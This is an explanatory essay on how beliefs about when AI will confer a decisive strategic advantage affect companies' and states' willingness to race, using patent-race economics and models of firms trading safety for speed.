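# How Beliefs About Time to Decisive Advantage Affect the Willingness to Race in AI

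## What does the claim about time and racing say?

A technology race is a contest in which each actor, usually a company or a state, spends money or accepts risk to reach a goal before a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to land people on the Moon in the 1960s. In the 2020s, politicians and executives began to describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, both among companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the idea of a race took hold in the United States, but they think China does not yet appear bent on racing.

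Explanations of why anyone joins such a race often assume that people will invest heavily in a technology that will arrive soon enough to help them, but not in a more distant one. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, includes this assumption in the American case for racing, which requires that the United States be able to get decisive AI "within a timeframe short enough to justify the major investment". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise includes "soon" in the first of four premises behind the case for racing, and adds that many people would care less about the technology if it lay far in the future. Both works use the assumption as a premise without testing it.

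The claim is about what actors do, which may differ from what is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the AI companies to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The companies' effort is real, but it doesn't show whether racing benefits them.

### The terms

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower or dictate terms to all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in 2014 for an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". A state would have one if it could disarm every other nuclear power without retaliation, but not if it merely had somewhat better aircraft. Even great superiority can fall short. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the stronger side failed to impose the government it wanted.

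Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, so that one system could do the job of an accountant, a chemist or a translator. Definitions differ in the level of ability they require. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and on that scale scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require the level of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, which is a much higher standard. Two executives who both predict "AGI by 2030" may therefore mean systems that would arrive years apart. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it can do everything a person can.

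A timeline is an actor's belief about when a given capability will arrive, ideally expressed as a probability distribution. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 percent. Many people now expect AGI much sooner, within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here. The chance of early arrival can matter most for racing, and the midpoint of the distribution does not show it. Two governments may both see even odds of arrival by 2035, while one sees a 5 percent chance by 2028 and the other a 25 percent chance, and that early chance may determine whether a programme is funded.

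Discounting means giving a later payoff less weight than an earlier one. *Measuring Time Preferences*, by Ericson, Laibson and White, traces the standard model to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937. In that model, the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each period of delay. The discount rate is the percentage by which it shrinks each year. At 5 percent, a dollar due in six years counts for about 74 cents today.

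The relevant window is the period within which a payoff must arrive to be of any use to the actor. Discounting reduces a payoff's value gradually as the delay grows, but a payoff that arrives after the window closes is worth nothing, whatever the actor's discount rate. For example, a government that cares only about its current four-year term may hardly react when the expected date moves from year one to year three, then lose interest altogether when it moves from year three to year five.

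### Four forms of the claim

"Nearer dates make actors race harder" bundles together four predictions. When an actor comes to expect a payoff sooner, it should be

1. more likely to enter the contest,
2. willing to spend more once inside,
3. willing to give up more safety for speed,
4. slower to quit when costs rise or a rival pulls ahead.

Together these make up the actor's willingness to race, but one can rise while another falls. A distant date can encourage entry, because a small research team is a cheap way to keep a place in a contest that may intensify later. Entry can also become less attractive when the date is very near, because a country without advanced chips that expects AGI in two years may conclude that it has already missed its chance.

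Effort and safety can also change independently. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that a company can meet such terms and put in as much effort as before. Safety can also respond to something other than how close the finish is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on pairs of people playing a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. From that point on the expected time left stays the same, so a player's position relative to the rival can explain a later shift in behaviour, but a nearer finish cannot.

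An actor deciding whether to quit the race compares the prize only with the cost that remains. If it has already paid most of the cost, it may keep racing despite a delay that would have stopped it from starting.

### Five beliefs behind one date

A remark such as "they race because they think AGI is close" can refer to at least five beliefs: when the actor will reach AGI, when its rival will, how large the prize is, how long a lead would last, and how dangerous the system is.

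The two arrival dates are the easiest to confuse. A government that expects its own system in 2040 and its rival's in 2030 has an urgent fear of its rival even though its own payoff is remote. If it speeds up, the reason is preemption, which means moving earlier than it otherwise would to stop a rival from moving first, and has little to do with impatience. The fear can also be baseless. *Are you really in a race?* recalls that Germany had decided against a Manhattan Project of its own in 1942.

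Gan's model shows how much the distinction can matter. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to put into research. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all three stand to gain, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. The model expresses the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month, sustained for a year, gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes the labs 18 months when they race and would take 69 months under a common speed rule.

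At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard over the whole period by 0.083. Impatience for the payoff and disregard for the harm to other labs would make a lab refuse that month only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075. The labs refuse it anyway, and Gan attributes the difference to competition with rivals. That difference is a remainder, because Gan tuned the strength of the competition until the labs raced at a speed fixed in advance. It also depends on a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, or about 3 percent a year. At ten times that rate, which might suit an impatient investor, the same arithmetic raises the 0.0075 to 0.075, and rivalry would then explain very little of the labs' refusal to wait.

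Expecting AGI soon may do less to make an actor race, depending on what the actor believes AGI would bring and how large a lead it thinks a decisive advantage requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing an AGI race is far less frightening if AGI brings no decisive strategic advantage, because the loser can catch up. They also doubt that any single step in capability would bring one. If AI improves by levels, an actor at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. An actor who believes this could expect AGI next year without expecting a decisive advantage soon.

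The effect of danger is less clear. Grace compares the race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first and unsure whether its own horse holds treasure or soldiers. For someone who suspects that the AI is dangerous, a nearer date is a reason to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. If a catastrophe would fall on every player no matter who caused it, the loss is the same whether a player moves first or lets the rival do so, so it cancels out and the fear of coming second decides. This holds only if the rival's system would be just as dangerous as one's own and waiting would make neither safer. In Gan's model, waiting does make development safer over most of the range that matters, because safety research has time to accumulate.

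### Where windows come from

Some windows come from events outside the technology. A weapon that arrives after the armistice is useless for that war. An elected government has until the next election, and a minister who funds a ten-year programme will probably leave the credit to a successor. A company without profits has until its money runs out, but it can extend that window by persuading investors that AGI is near and raising more cash. The belief then keeps the company in the race through its funding, independently of how its managers value the future.

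A rival's expected arrival sets another kind of window. Scholars of war have long studied "windows of opportunity and vulnerability", periods in which a state is stronger or weaker than it soon will be. Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that larger windows raise the danger of preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Much of this danger comes from perception. According to teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, real advantages from moving first are "very rare", but the illusion of them is common. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, found that political scientists had mostly borrowed economists' smooth discounting model and otherwise paid little attention to how governments weigh the future.

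Believing that a rival will soon build advanced AI can also be a reason to leave the race. In its Charter, as quoted in *The rival AI deployment problem*, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building advanced AI, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

### Does an AI race have a finish line?

The claim assumes that there is a decisive advantage to reach. Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny this in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The Moon race ended with a landing, whereas military AI capabilities accumulate steadily, and the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the other side or cripple it permanently. Rivals also catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. *Most Technologies Aren't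 Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but left the balance of power unchanged, and which every developed country now has. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, with no slightly worse version in between. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate AI races between the United States and China, including the races to bring AI into the economy and into national security agencies.

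Research on measuring AI progress gives the sceptics some support. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats intelligence as continuous and many-sided, and proposes scoring systems on ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system can outperform most people on eight of them and trail on two, so its scores would not identify a single day on which AGI arrived.

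Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a race needs a goal, remarking that there is "no GDP race", and answer that a decisive strategic advantage is one. The most likely route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this would have "huge implications" for both control and science, and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish, and that limited supplies of chips and electricity would slow a self-improving system long enough for others to catch up.

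Arbel and Tokson's four-month example is weaker here than it looks, because the value of a four-month lead depends on the pace of progress. In Gan's scenario, the leader needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and only 3 to cover the second. A rival four months behind would not yet be halfway when the leader finished. Nobody knows whether real progress will accelerate like that. But the claim about time and racing concerns what actors expect, and an actor who expects such acceleration will believe the race has a finish line, even though Arbel and Tokson do not.

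The dispute also affects what "the date" refers to. A company that sells AI services collects revenue every month, long before AGI. Its spending may follow that revenue and respond little to any forecast about the later payoff from AGI.

### What would count against the claim

The most direct counterexample would be actors who spend heavily even though they think decisive advantage is far off, provided that they expect no earlier payoff and don't fear that a rival will get there sooner. Actors who hold back even though they think it is near would count against the simple version of the claim. Their restraint would fit a version in which belief in danger can outweigh belief in nearness, but only if they feared the system before they slowed down. Programmes that survive repeated delays would count against the fourth form in particular, unless each new date still fell inside the window or most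 of the money had already been spent. These exceptions need their own evidence, because someone who can invent a hidden fear or a longer window after the fact can explain away any counterexample.

A correlation between near expected dates and high spending is only limited evidence that the expectations cause the spending. Companies that need money benefit from announcing near dates, so their public timelines may not match their beliefs. Spending can also shorten timelines. Arbel and Tokson describe the race idea as a self-fulfilling belief. Each side sees the other's investment and concludes that the contest is urgent, and the money brings the technology closer. The most informative cases are those in which an expected date moved for some outside reason, such as a failed test or new intelligence, while the prize, the rival and the danger stayed roughly the same.

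## How does the expected date change the value of racing?

Economists began modelling patent races in the late 1970s, long before anyone applied the theory to AI. In a patent race, several firms pursue the same invention and the first to make it takes the reward. In these models, a later invention date lowers the value of racing only under certain conditions, and much depends on whether the delay affects one racer or all of them.

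### Building the model

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumes that each firm pays once, at the start, for a constant hazard rate of making the invention. The firm's expected wait is one divided by its hazard rate, so if the wait rises from ten years to fifty, the hazard rate has fallen from 0.1 a year to 0.02.

Let h be the firm's own hazard rate, a the combined hazard rate of its rivals, r its discount rate, V the prize and C the one-off cost. Since any of the firms could end the race, the chance that it is still open after t years is e^(−(h+a)t). While it is open, the firm wins at the rate h. A prize won in year t counts today for only V·e^(−rt). Multiplying these together and adding up over all future years gives the value of racing:

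hV/(r + h + a) − C

Without discounting, the first part would be V times the firm's chance of eventually winning, h/(h + a). The r in the denominator reduces this value to account for the wait.

The formula adds the rival's hazard rate to the discount rate because both reduce the value of a future prize by a constant proportion each year. The rival's hazard rate does this because the rival may already have taken the prize by then. A firm with a discount rate of 5 percent, facing a rival with a hazard rate of 20 percent a year, therefore values its own chance at the prize exactly as a firm with no rivals and a discount rate of 25 percent would. Someone who saw only the firm's choices could easily mistake its fear of the rival for impatience.

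The prize in Loury's model is a stream of income that lasts forever, so the discount rate matters twice: it reduces the prize's value for the wait before victory and again for the years of income afterward. Doubling the rate from 5 to 10 percent lowers the present value of a single payment by about an eighth in the example below, but it lowers the value of a perpetual income by more than half. An actor that wants AI for lasting power or profit is therefore more sensitive to its discount rate than one that wants a single payout.

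Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply to Loury, changed the way the firm pays. Their firm also spends x a year until somebody wins. Leaving aside any initial cost, racing is then worth

(hV − x)/(r + h + a)

Each year in the race brings an expected gain of hV and costs x, and the denominator converts the difference into a present value. Loury's firm has no reason to quit, because it has already paid everything. Lee and Wilde's firm should quit when hV falls below x, which doesn't depend on the discount rate or the rival. In their model, impatience and competition can therefore make racing nearly worthless, but they can't make it a loss. Only a later expected date for the firm's own success, a higher yearly cost or a smaller prize can do that.

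### Whose date slips?

Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent, the firm's own hazard rate is 0.1 and its rival's is 0.2. Working alone, the firm would need ten years on average and the rival five. The table shows the expected prize, before costs, when one or both of these times are five times as long.

| What slips fivefold | Average wait, own and rival | Expected prize at a 5 percent discount rate | Expected prize without discounting |
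|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 and 5 years | 0.286V | 0.333V |
| Own date only | 50 and 5 years | 0.074V | 0.091V |
| Both dates | 50 and 25 years | 0.182V | 0.333V |
| Rival's date only | 10 and 25 years | 0.526V | 0.714V |

When only the firm's own date slips, racing loses about three quarters of its value to the firm. Most of that loss comes from the rival winning far more often, rather than from the firm's impatience. When both dates slip, the firm's chance of winning stays at one in three, so racing loses value only if the firm discounts later payoffs.

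If both dates become k times as distant, the expected prize becomes hV/(kr + h + a), the same as if the dates had stayed put and the firm's discount rate had been multiplied by k. A fivefold delay therefore has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 5 percent to 25 percent. A perfectly patient firm has a discount rate of zero, so the delay doesn't change its expected prize.

This matters for AI because much of the news about timing concerns the technology itself. If a method that every laboratory uses stops working, all of them are delayed, whereas an export ban that cuts one country off from advanced chips mainly delays that country. A theory of racing based only on "the date of AGI" would not distinguish between the two events, although in this example the delayed actor loses twice as much of the prize from one as from the other.

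A firm decides whether to enter based on the value of the whole race, so one facing a one-off cost of 0.2V would enter at the original dates but stay out after a shared slip. The gain from a little extra speed determines how hard it pushes. Raising its hazard rate by 10% would add 0.020V to its expected prize at the original dates, 0.015V after a shared slip, and 0.007V after a slip in its own date alone.

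Delay reduces the value of a prize less when the hazard rate is constant, because there is always some chance of success tomorrow. At a 5 percent discount rate, a prize certain to arrive in exactly fifty years is worth 0.08V today. With a constant hazard rate and an average wait of fifty years, it is worth 0.29V, and nearly all of that value comes from the possibility of early arrival. Grossman and Shapiro (1985) proved a related result for a firm without rivals in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*. Between two projects of the same expected difficulty, the firm always prefers the one whose difficulty is less certain. So if two actors give the same average date for AGI, the more uncertain one has the stronger reason to enter the race.

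### Why a patient actor may still care about time

Governments sometimes claim to think in decades, and some people who care about the long-term future reject discounting altogether. Delay can still matter to them if they face a deadline or ongoing expenses.

Suppose the firm that doesn't discount has a relevant window of four years. At the original dates, its chance of winning within that window is 23 percent. If both dates become five times as distant, the chance falls to 7 percent. Its chance of winning eventually is still one in three, but most of those wins would now come after the window closes.

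Running costs reduce the value of racing more slowly. Suppose the same firm has no deadline but pays 0.02V for each year in the race. At the original dates, racing is worth 0.267V. After both dates slip fivefold, it is worth nothing, because the firm's project would take fifty years on average, so its expected gain of 0.02V a year only covers its running costs.

In these models, a shared delay can therefore reduce the value of racing only through impatience, deadlines or running costs. Running costs should weigh most on an actor with a large payroll and little income.

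Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, modeled a race with a deadline and let firms change their effort as it approached. She described the final date as "Doomsday", or as the time when firms give up because they have concluded that the innovation is infeasible. Each firm's effort rises all the way to the deadline. Part of the increase comes from the discount rate, but much of it remains when that rate is zero. With two firms and a reward only for the winner, each works 50% harder at the deadline than it did when the deadline was remote. As the deadline approaches, a firm that fails this year has fewer years left in which to succeed, so success now is worth more by comparison.

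In Reinganum's model, when the deadline is later, firms plan to do more work in total but do less at any given moment. A later deadline can therefore make entering the race more attractive while making the race less intense. A goal that requires more knowledge also reduces effort throughout the period if the winner gets much more than its imitators, but it increases effort for most of the period if imitators earn as much as the winner.

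Grossman and Shapiro objected that the changes in effort in Reinganum's closely related 1981 model resulted only from its assumed final date. That is a fair criticism if the model is applied to a commercial laboratory with no real deadline, but for a wartime weapons programme the final date is the most important thing to model.

### Effort near the finish

A firm with no deadline and no rivals may also speed up as it gets closer. In Grossman and Shapiro's model of such a firm, it wins a prize after making a known amount of progress, and spending buys progress with diminishing returns. If the firm discounts the future, it can save by postponing some of the cost, so its spending rises as the project advances. If it doesn't discount, it spends at the constant rate that buys the most progress per dollar.

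Their equations have a simple solution if doubling the speed always requires four times the spending. Suppose the prize is $2 billion, the discount rate is 5 percent, the distance is 100 units, and $1 million a year buys one unit of progress a year. The firm starts by spending $25 million a year and raises this to $100 million a year by the time it finishes, about 14 years later. If a breakthrough on the first day halves the distance, the firm immediately raises its spending to $56 million a year and expects to finish in just under six years. At a distance of 200 units or more, it would never start. The firm's extra spending after the breakthrough is due only to the shorter distance, since the model has no rival and the prize and discount rate haven't changed.

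A more impatient firm, meaning one with a higher discount rate, spends less at the beginning of such a project and more at the end. Grossman and Shapiro could not say in general whether it would finish sooner or later.

Lichtenberg (1988), in *Ir&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, tested the prediction on data from individual projects at American defence contractors and found that investment tended to rise as a project neared completion. This fits the theory, but investment may rise simply because building and testing a prototype costs more than the earlier research.

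*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models two competing firms that must each complete two stages, such as research and then development. At every point, a firm speeds up until the cost of going slightly faster equals the gain from succeeding now, which is the value of success minus the value of its current position. A firm that stays in the race therefore works harder if its current position gets worse while the value of success stays the same.

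Impatience can make a firm less willing to enter a race but faster once it has entered. One example is a race with one stage left between two identical firms whose costs rise with the square of their speed. The costs are set so that each firm has a hazard rate of 0.100 when neither discounts the future. Raising the discount rate to 5 percent cuts the value of the race to each firm from 0.33 to 0.26 of the prize, but raises each firm's hazard rate to about 0.111. An AI company's speed may therefore be a misleading guide to its patience.

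Annual spending is also an awkward measure because it can fall sharply while a firm's willingness to pay for the prize stays the same. In the same example without discounting, suppose that any given speed becomes 25 times as expensive. Each firm then slows down by a factor of 25 and spends a twenty-fifth as much per year, for 25 times as long. It values the race as before and expects to spend the same total.

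In the two-stage race, the leader always outspends the follower. If the follower catches up, both speed up, and they compete hardest when they are level in the final stage. Grossman and Shapiro showed that this doesn't require discounting. In their example with a discount rate of zero, both firms would prefer to go slowly throughout, but once either finishes the first stage, each switches to the fast pace because the other does. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that the leader tries harder and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran laboratory patent races with varying starting positions and distances to the target, and found that average effort was highest among tied players.

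A burst of spending late in a race could come from nearness to the goal, nearness to the rival, or both. We can separate these causes by looking at races where the leader is close to the finish and the follower is far behind. If nearness to the goal drives the leader, it should spend more even as the follower falls further behind. This happened in most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations. They also found cases in which the leader spent less, because losing a serious competitor reduced its effort more than nearing the finish increased it.

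### How a nearer rival changes effort

The models differ on how competition changes a firm's spending because they differ on how the firm pays for research. Among identical firms, Loury found that each spends less when more rivals enter, while Lee and Wilde found that each spends more.

Reinganum attributes the difference to when firms pay. In Loury's model, a firm pays its full cost up front, so an additional rival lowers its expected reward but leaves its cost unchanged. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm stops paying as soon as someone wins, so an additional rival lowers both its expected reward and its expected cost. Loury's model has an exception in which a clear favourite, whose own hazard rate exceeds the rival's plus the discount rate, spends more in response to a somewhat faster rival.

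AI developers have both up-front and running costs. A data centre is mostly an up-front cost, though its owner can use it for other things if it loses the race. Salaries and electricity are running costs, which a company can stop paying. News that a rival is close might therefore discourage a company from ordering a new data centre but lead it to work its existing staff and chips harder. The patent-race models don't show which effect is larger.

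### When followers quit

In all the models with a constant hazard rate, a firm's chance of success this year doesn't depend on what it did last year. Doraszelski (2003) points out that the knowledge a firm has gained from past research is therefore irrelevant to its current effort, so no firm is ever ahead or behind. To explain why an actor would give up on a race after falling behind, a model has to let past progress affect the chance of success.

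In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) let a firm's hazard rate grow with its experience. They considered a prize large enough to reward one firm but too small to cover the costs of two firms racing to the end. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other never enters. If both raced, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing was profitable whatever its rival did. The follower, still facing a loss, would then have to quit. It can foresee this, so it stays out even though it might have won by luck. Economists call this epsilon-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

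The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues restored competition by splitting the work into two stages and leaving completion of the first to chance. A follower might then leapfrog the leader, overtaking it in progress and becoming the favourite to win.

A firm's position relative to its rival can decide whether it should race, even when its own expected date, its costs and the prize stay the same. Suppose each firm in the second stage has a hazard rate of 0.2, a running cost of 0.08V a year and a discount rate of 5 percent. A firm alone in that stage expects to earn 0.48V, and two firms sharing it expect 0.27V each. Now take a firm still in the first stage, where it has a hazard rate of 0.1 and pays 0.04V a year. If finishing first would leave it alone in the second stage, each year of work brings an expected gain of 0.048V, which exceeds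 the yearly cost, so the firm should race. If its rival has already finished the first stage, each year brings only 0.027V, and the firm should quit.

Fudenberg and colleagues also studied firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. Each firm needs a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period it can take one step or sprint by taking two, which costs more than twice as much. A firm two or more steps behind drops out. If the finish is not too far off, a firm one step behind sometimes drops out and sometimes sprints, and the leader sometimes sprints so that the follower can't predict its pace. Level firms both sprint once they are close enough to the finish. A bigger prize makes level firms start sprinting further from the finish, but a firm two steps behind still drops out.

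The shorter the delay before firms see a rival's progress, the smaller the gap a follower can hope to close. As the delay approaches zero, only firms that are exactly level compete. Secrecy therefore helps keep a race going in this model, because a follower can catch up before the leader knows to respond.

Fudenberg and colleagues saw no need for an explicit discount rate there and assumed only that firms slightly prefer an earlier reward. Followers in their model leave mainly because they can't expect to recover their costs, rather than because they are impatient. A deadline can also make followers leave. If a substitute will make the patent worthless on a known date, any follower that joins the race leaves after some fixed time, while the leader continues.

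In other models, a firm that falls behind may keep racing. In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, it often stays in but cuts its spending. It is more likely to quit when fixed running costs are high, the prize is small or the future is heavily discounted. Grossman and Shapiro showed that a firm could respond to falling behind by speeding up, but this never happened in their simulations. In Doraszelski's model, where firms accumulate knowledge, a follower may also try to catch up.

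*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes a race in which the winner often behaves exactly as it would have with no rival. Which player wins depends partly on how much each values the prize, how efficiently it makes progress and how heavily it discounts the future. Beliefs about timing could therefore determine which player stays in the race without visibly changing that player's pace.

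### What repeated failure does to belief

The discussion so far has assumed that the racers know the goal is attainable. Real actors often don't know this, so they may take a year without success as evidence that the goal is further away than they had supposed, or that it can't be reached.

Suppose that an actor is 60 percent confident that a goal is feasible and believes that, if so, its hazard rate is 0.2 a year. The chance of ten years of failure is then 13.5 percent if the goal is feasible and 100 percent if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how well it predicted what happened, its confidence after ten such years should be about 17 percent:

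0.6 × 0.135 / (0.6 × 0.135 + 0.4) ≈ 0.17

At every point, the actor can truthfully say that if success is possible at all, it is five years away on average. This forecast never changes, but the actor has less and less reason to keep racing. Asking researchers only for a date would not reveal this decline.

If staying in the race costs 0.05V a year, the actor should leave when its confidence drops below 25 percent, because the expected yearly gain, 0.2V times that confidence, is then less than the cost. An actor that starts at 60 percent confidence leaves after about seven and a half years. With the same costs and delays, one that starts at 90 percent stays for more than sixteen. Persistence through repeated delays may therefore reflect high initial confidence rather than unusual patience or a change in the prize.

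Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, modeled a race in which firms don't know how easy the innovation is. As time passes without success, firms become more pessimistic, invest less and may leave. If beliefs are held fixed, each firm tends to invest more when it has more competitors. But the number of firms also affects how fast beliefs change, so Malueg and Tsutsui could not conclude that firms invest more at every date in a more crowded race. In the example above, if two such actors tried for ten years and each saw the other fail, their confidence would fall from 60 percent to about 3 percent.

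Failure so far doesn't always discourage further spending. Grossman and Shapiro also examined a single firm that doesn't know how much work its project will take. If the chance that the next step will bring success keeps rising or holds steady, as it might for someone searching the last few rooms of a building, a firm that starts will raise its spending and finish the project. If that chance falls for a while, the firm may cut its spending or abandon the project, and any cut begins before the chance starts to fall. The same missed date could thus lead one actor to spend more because it believes few obstacles remain, and another to quit because it believes it has few ideas left to try.

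*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) describes two opposing effects of a rival's success. When a competitor completes an intermediate step, a firm is discouraged because it is now behind, but encouraged because it has learned that the project may be easier than it had feared.

A rival's breakthrough can encourage a firm more than it sets the firm back, because it shows that the goal is feasible. Suppose two firms each have a hazard rate of 0.2 if the goal is feasible, and a discount rate of 5 percent. One of them then makes a discovery that proves the goal feasible and doubles its own hazard rate. If the other firm had been only 17 percent confident that the goal was feasible, its expected prize rises from 0.08V to 0.31V, where V is the value of the prize. If it had already been certain, its expected prize falls from 0.44V to 0.31V. A rival's breakthrough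 should therefore draw in firms that doubted the goal was feasible, though it may lead firms that were already confident to drop out.

Firms that keep their results secret prevent this kind of learning. Moscarini and Squintani argue that researchers hide good news because it would attract competitors. Pessimists, who cannot see what optimists have found, then quit too early or never join. Results can also arrive slowly. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) model investors who share a belief about whether success is possible and who see the outcome of each investment only after a fixed lag. An actor in that position must set this year's spending before it knows what last year's spending achieved, and work it has already paid for may succeed after it stops investing.

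### Danger as a discount rate

Another reason to discount the prize is that a catastrophe might end everything before the prize arrives. If the chance of catastrophe is constant, say 2 percent a year, it is added to the denominator of the formula, as the rival's hazard rate is. An actor that cares equally about all future years should then behave as if it discounted the future at 2 percent a year, which gives it a reason to prefer a nearer prize. In the worked example, its expected prize at the original dates falls from 0.333V to 0.313V. If both dates become five times as distant, it falls to 0.250V, whereas without the risk of catastrophe it would have stayed at 0.333V.

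Growiec and Prettner (2025), as summarised in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, use this kind of reasoning to conclude that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in projects that would reduce it. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a safety programme that pays off in twenty years keeps 37 percent of its value. Adding a 2 percent yearly chance of catastrophe reduces that to 25 percent. The risk the programme is meant to reduce therefore makes it look like a worse investment, at least to someone who treats that risk as fixed.

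That last condition limits the argument. A 2 percent risk from an asteroid or somebody else's war belongs in the discount rate because the actor can't control it. If racing itself creates the risk, the actor can lower it by slowing down, and a fixed discount rate would leave out that choice. Models in which racers trade safety for speed make the risk depend on their decisions. The effect that Growiec and Prettner describe also requires people to respond to risk by discounting more heavily. The preemption result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* holds however patient the players are.

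## Do racers take more risks when the finish looks close?

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of racers who can trade safety for speed. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) describes it as a race in which several teams try to be the first to build AI. The others stop as soon as one succeeds, so only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster.

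*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on that model. A firm's capability is the speed it could reach with no precautions, and precautions slow it down. "Enmity", written e, measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. At e = 0 it is just as happy for the rival to win, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If n evenly matched firms compete and the chance of avoiding disaster is S, each firm can expect a payoff of

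S/n + (1 − e)S(n − 1)/n

With two firms and S = 0.8, that comes to 0.8 without enmity and 0.4 with full enmity. A hostile firm therefore has less to lose from a disaster and more to gain from winning. But the race in this model happens once and has no date, so a firm would take the same precautions whether the finish was two years away or twenty.

### A race of W rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built their model around the length of the race. Two companies compete for "AI supremacy", meaning leadership in some field of AI. A company that follows safety procedures needs W rounds to reach supremacy and win the prize, B. In each round the companies also share revenue b from their existing products, and the faster company gets more of it. Safety costs c a round. A company that ignores safety saves that cost and works s times as fast, but it runs a risk p of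 a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it ignores safety only half the time, it runs half the risk. In each round, an unsafe company may also get caught and lose that round's revenue.

The important quantity is B/W, the prize divided by the number of rounds needed to win it. In the early regime, B/W is far above b, the revenue from each round, so the prize matters much more than current revenue. In the late regime, B/W is far below b, and companies care mainly about what they earn along the way. Han and colleagues usually set B at 10,000 and b at 4, so B/W equals b when W is 2,500.

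In the early regime we can ignore revenue and safety costs. Average earnings per round are then simple:

- Two safe companies finish together and split the prize, so each earns B/2W.
- Two unsafe companies also split it, but they finish sooner and may lose it to a disaster, so each earns (1 − p)sB/2W.
- An unsafe company facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns (1 − p)sB/W, while the safe company earns nothing.

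The companies are better off all safe than all unsafe when 1 is greater than (1 − p)s, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

What they will actually do is a separate matter. Han and colleagues don't assume that companies work out the best strategy. They simulate a population of 100 companies that tend to copy whoever is doing better. At the usual setting, a company comparing itself with one that earns 10 more per round copies it 73 percent of the time, and it copies an equally successful company half the time. Safe play tends to spread in such a population if it earns more than unsafe play against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Adding up the two cases gives B/2W for safe play and (1 − p)(sB/W + sB/2W) for unsafe play. Safe play comes out ahead when 1 is greater than 3s(1 − p), or

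p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, companies do best by being unsafe when the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, and imitation leads them to be unsafe. Above 78 percent, they do best by being safe, and imitation leads them to be safe. In between, they would all be better off safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think it is the only part of the early regime where safety rules are needed. With five companies, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent, because a single unsafe company can take the prize from all the safe ones.

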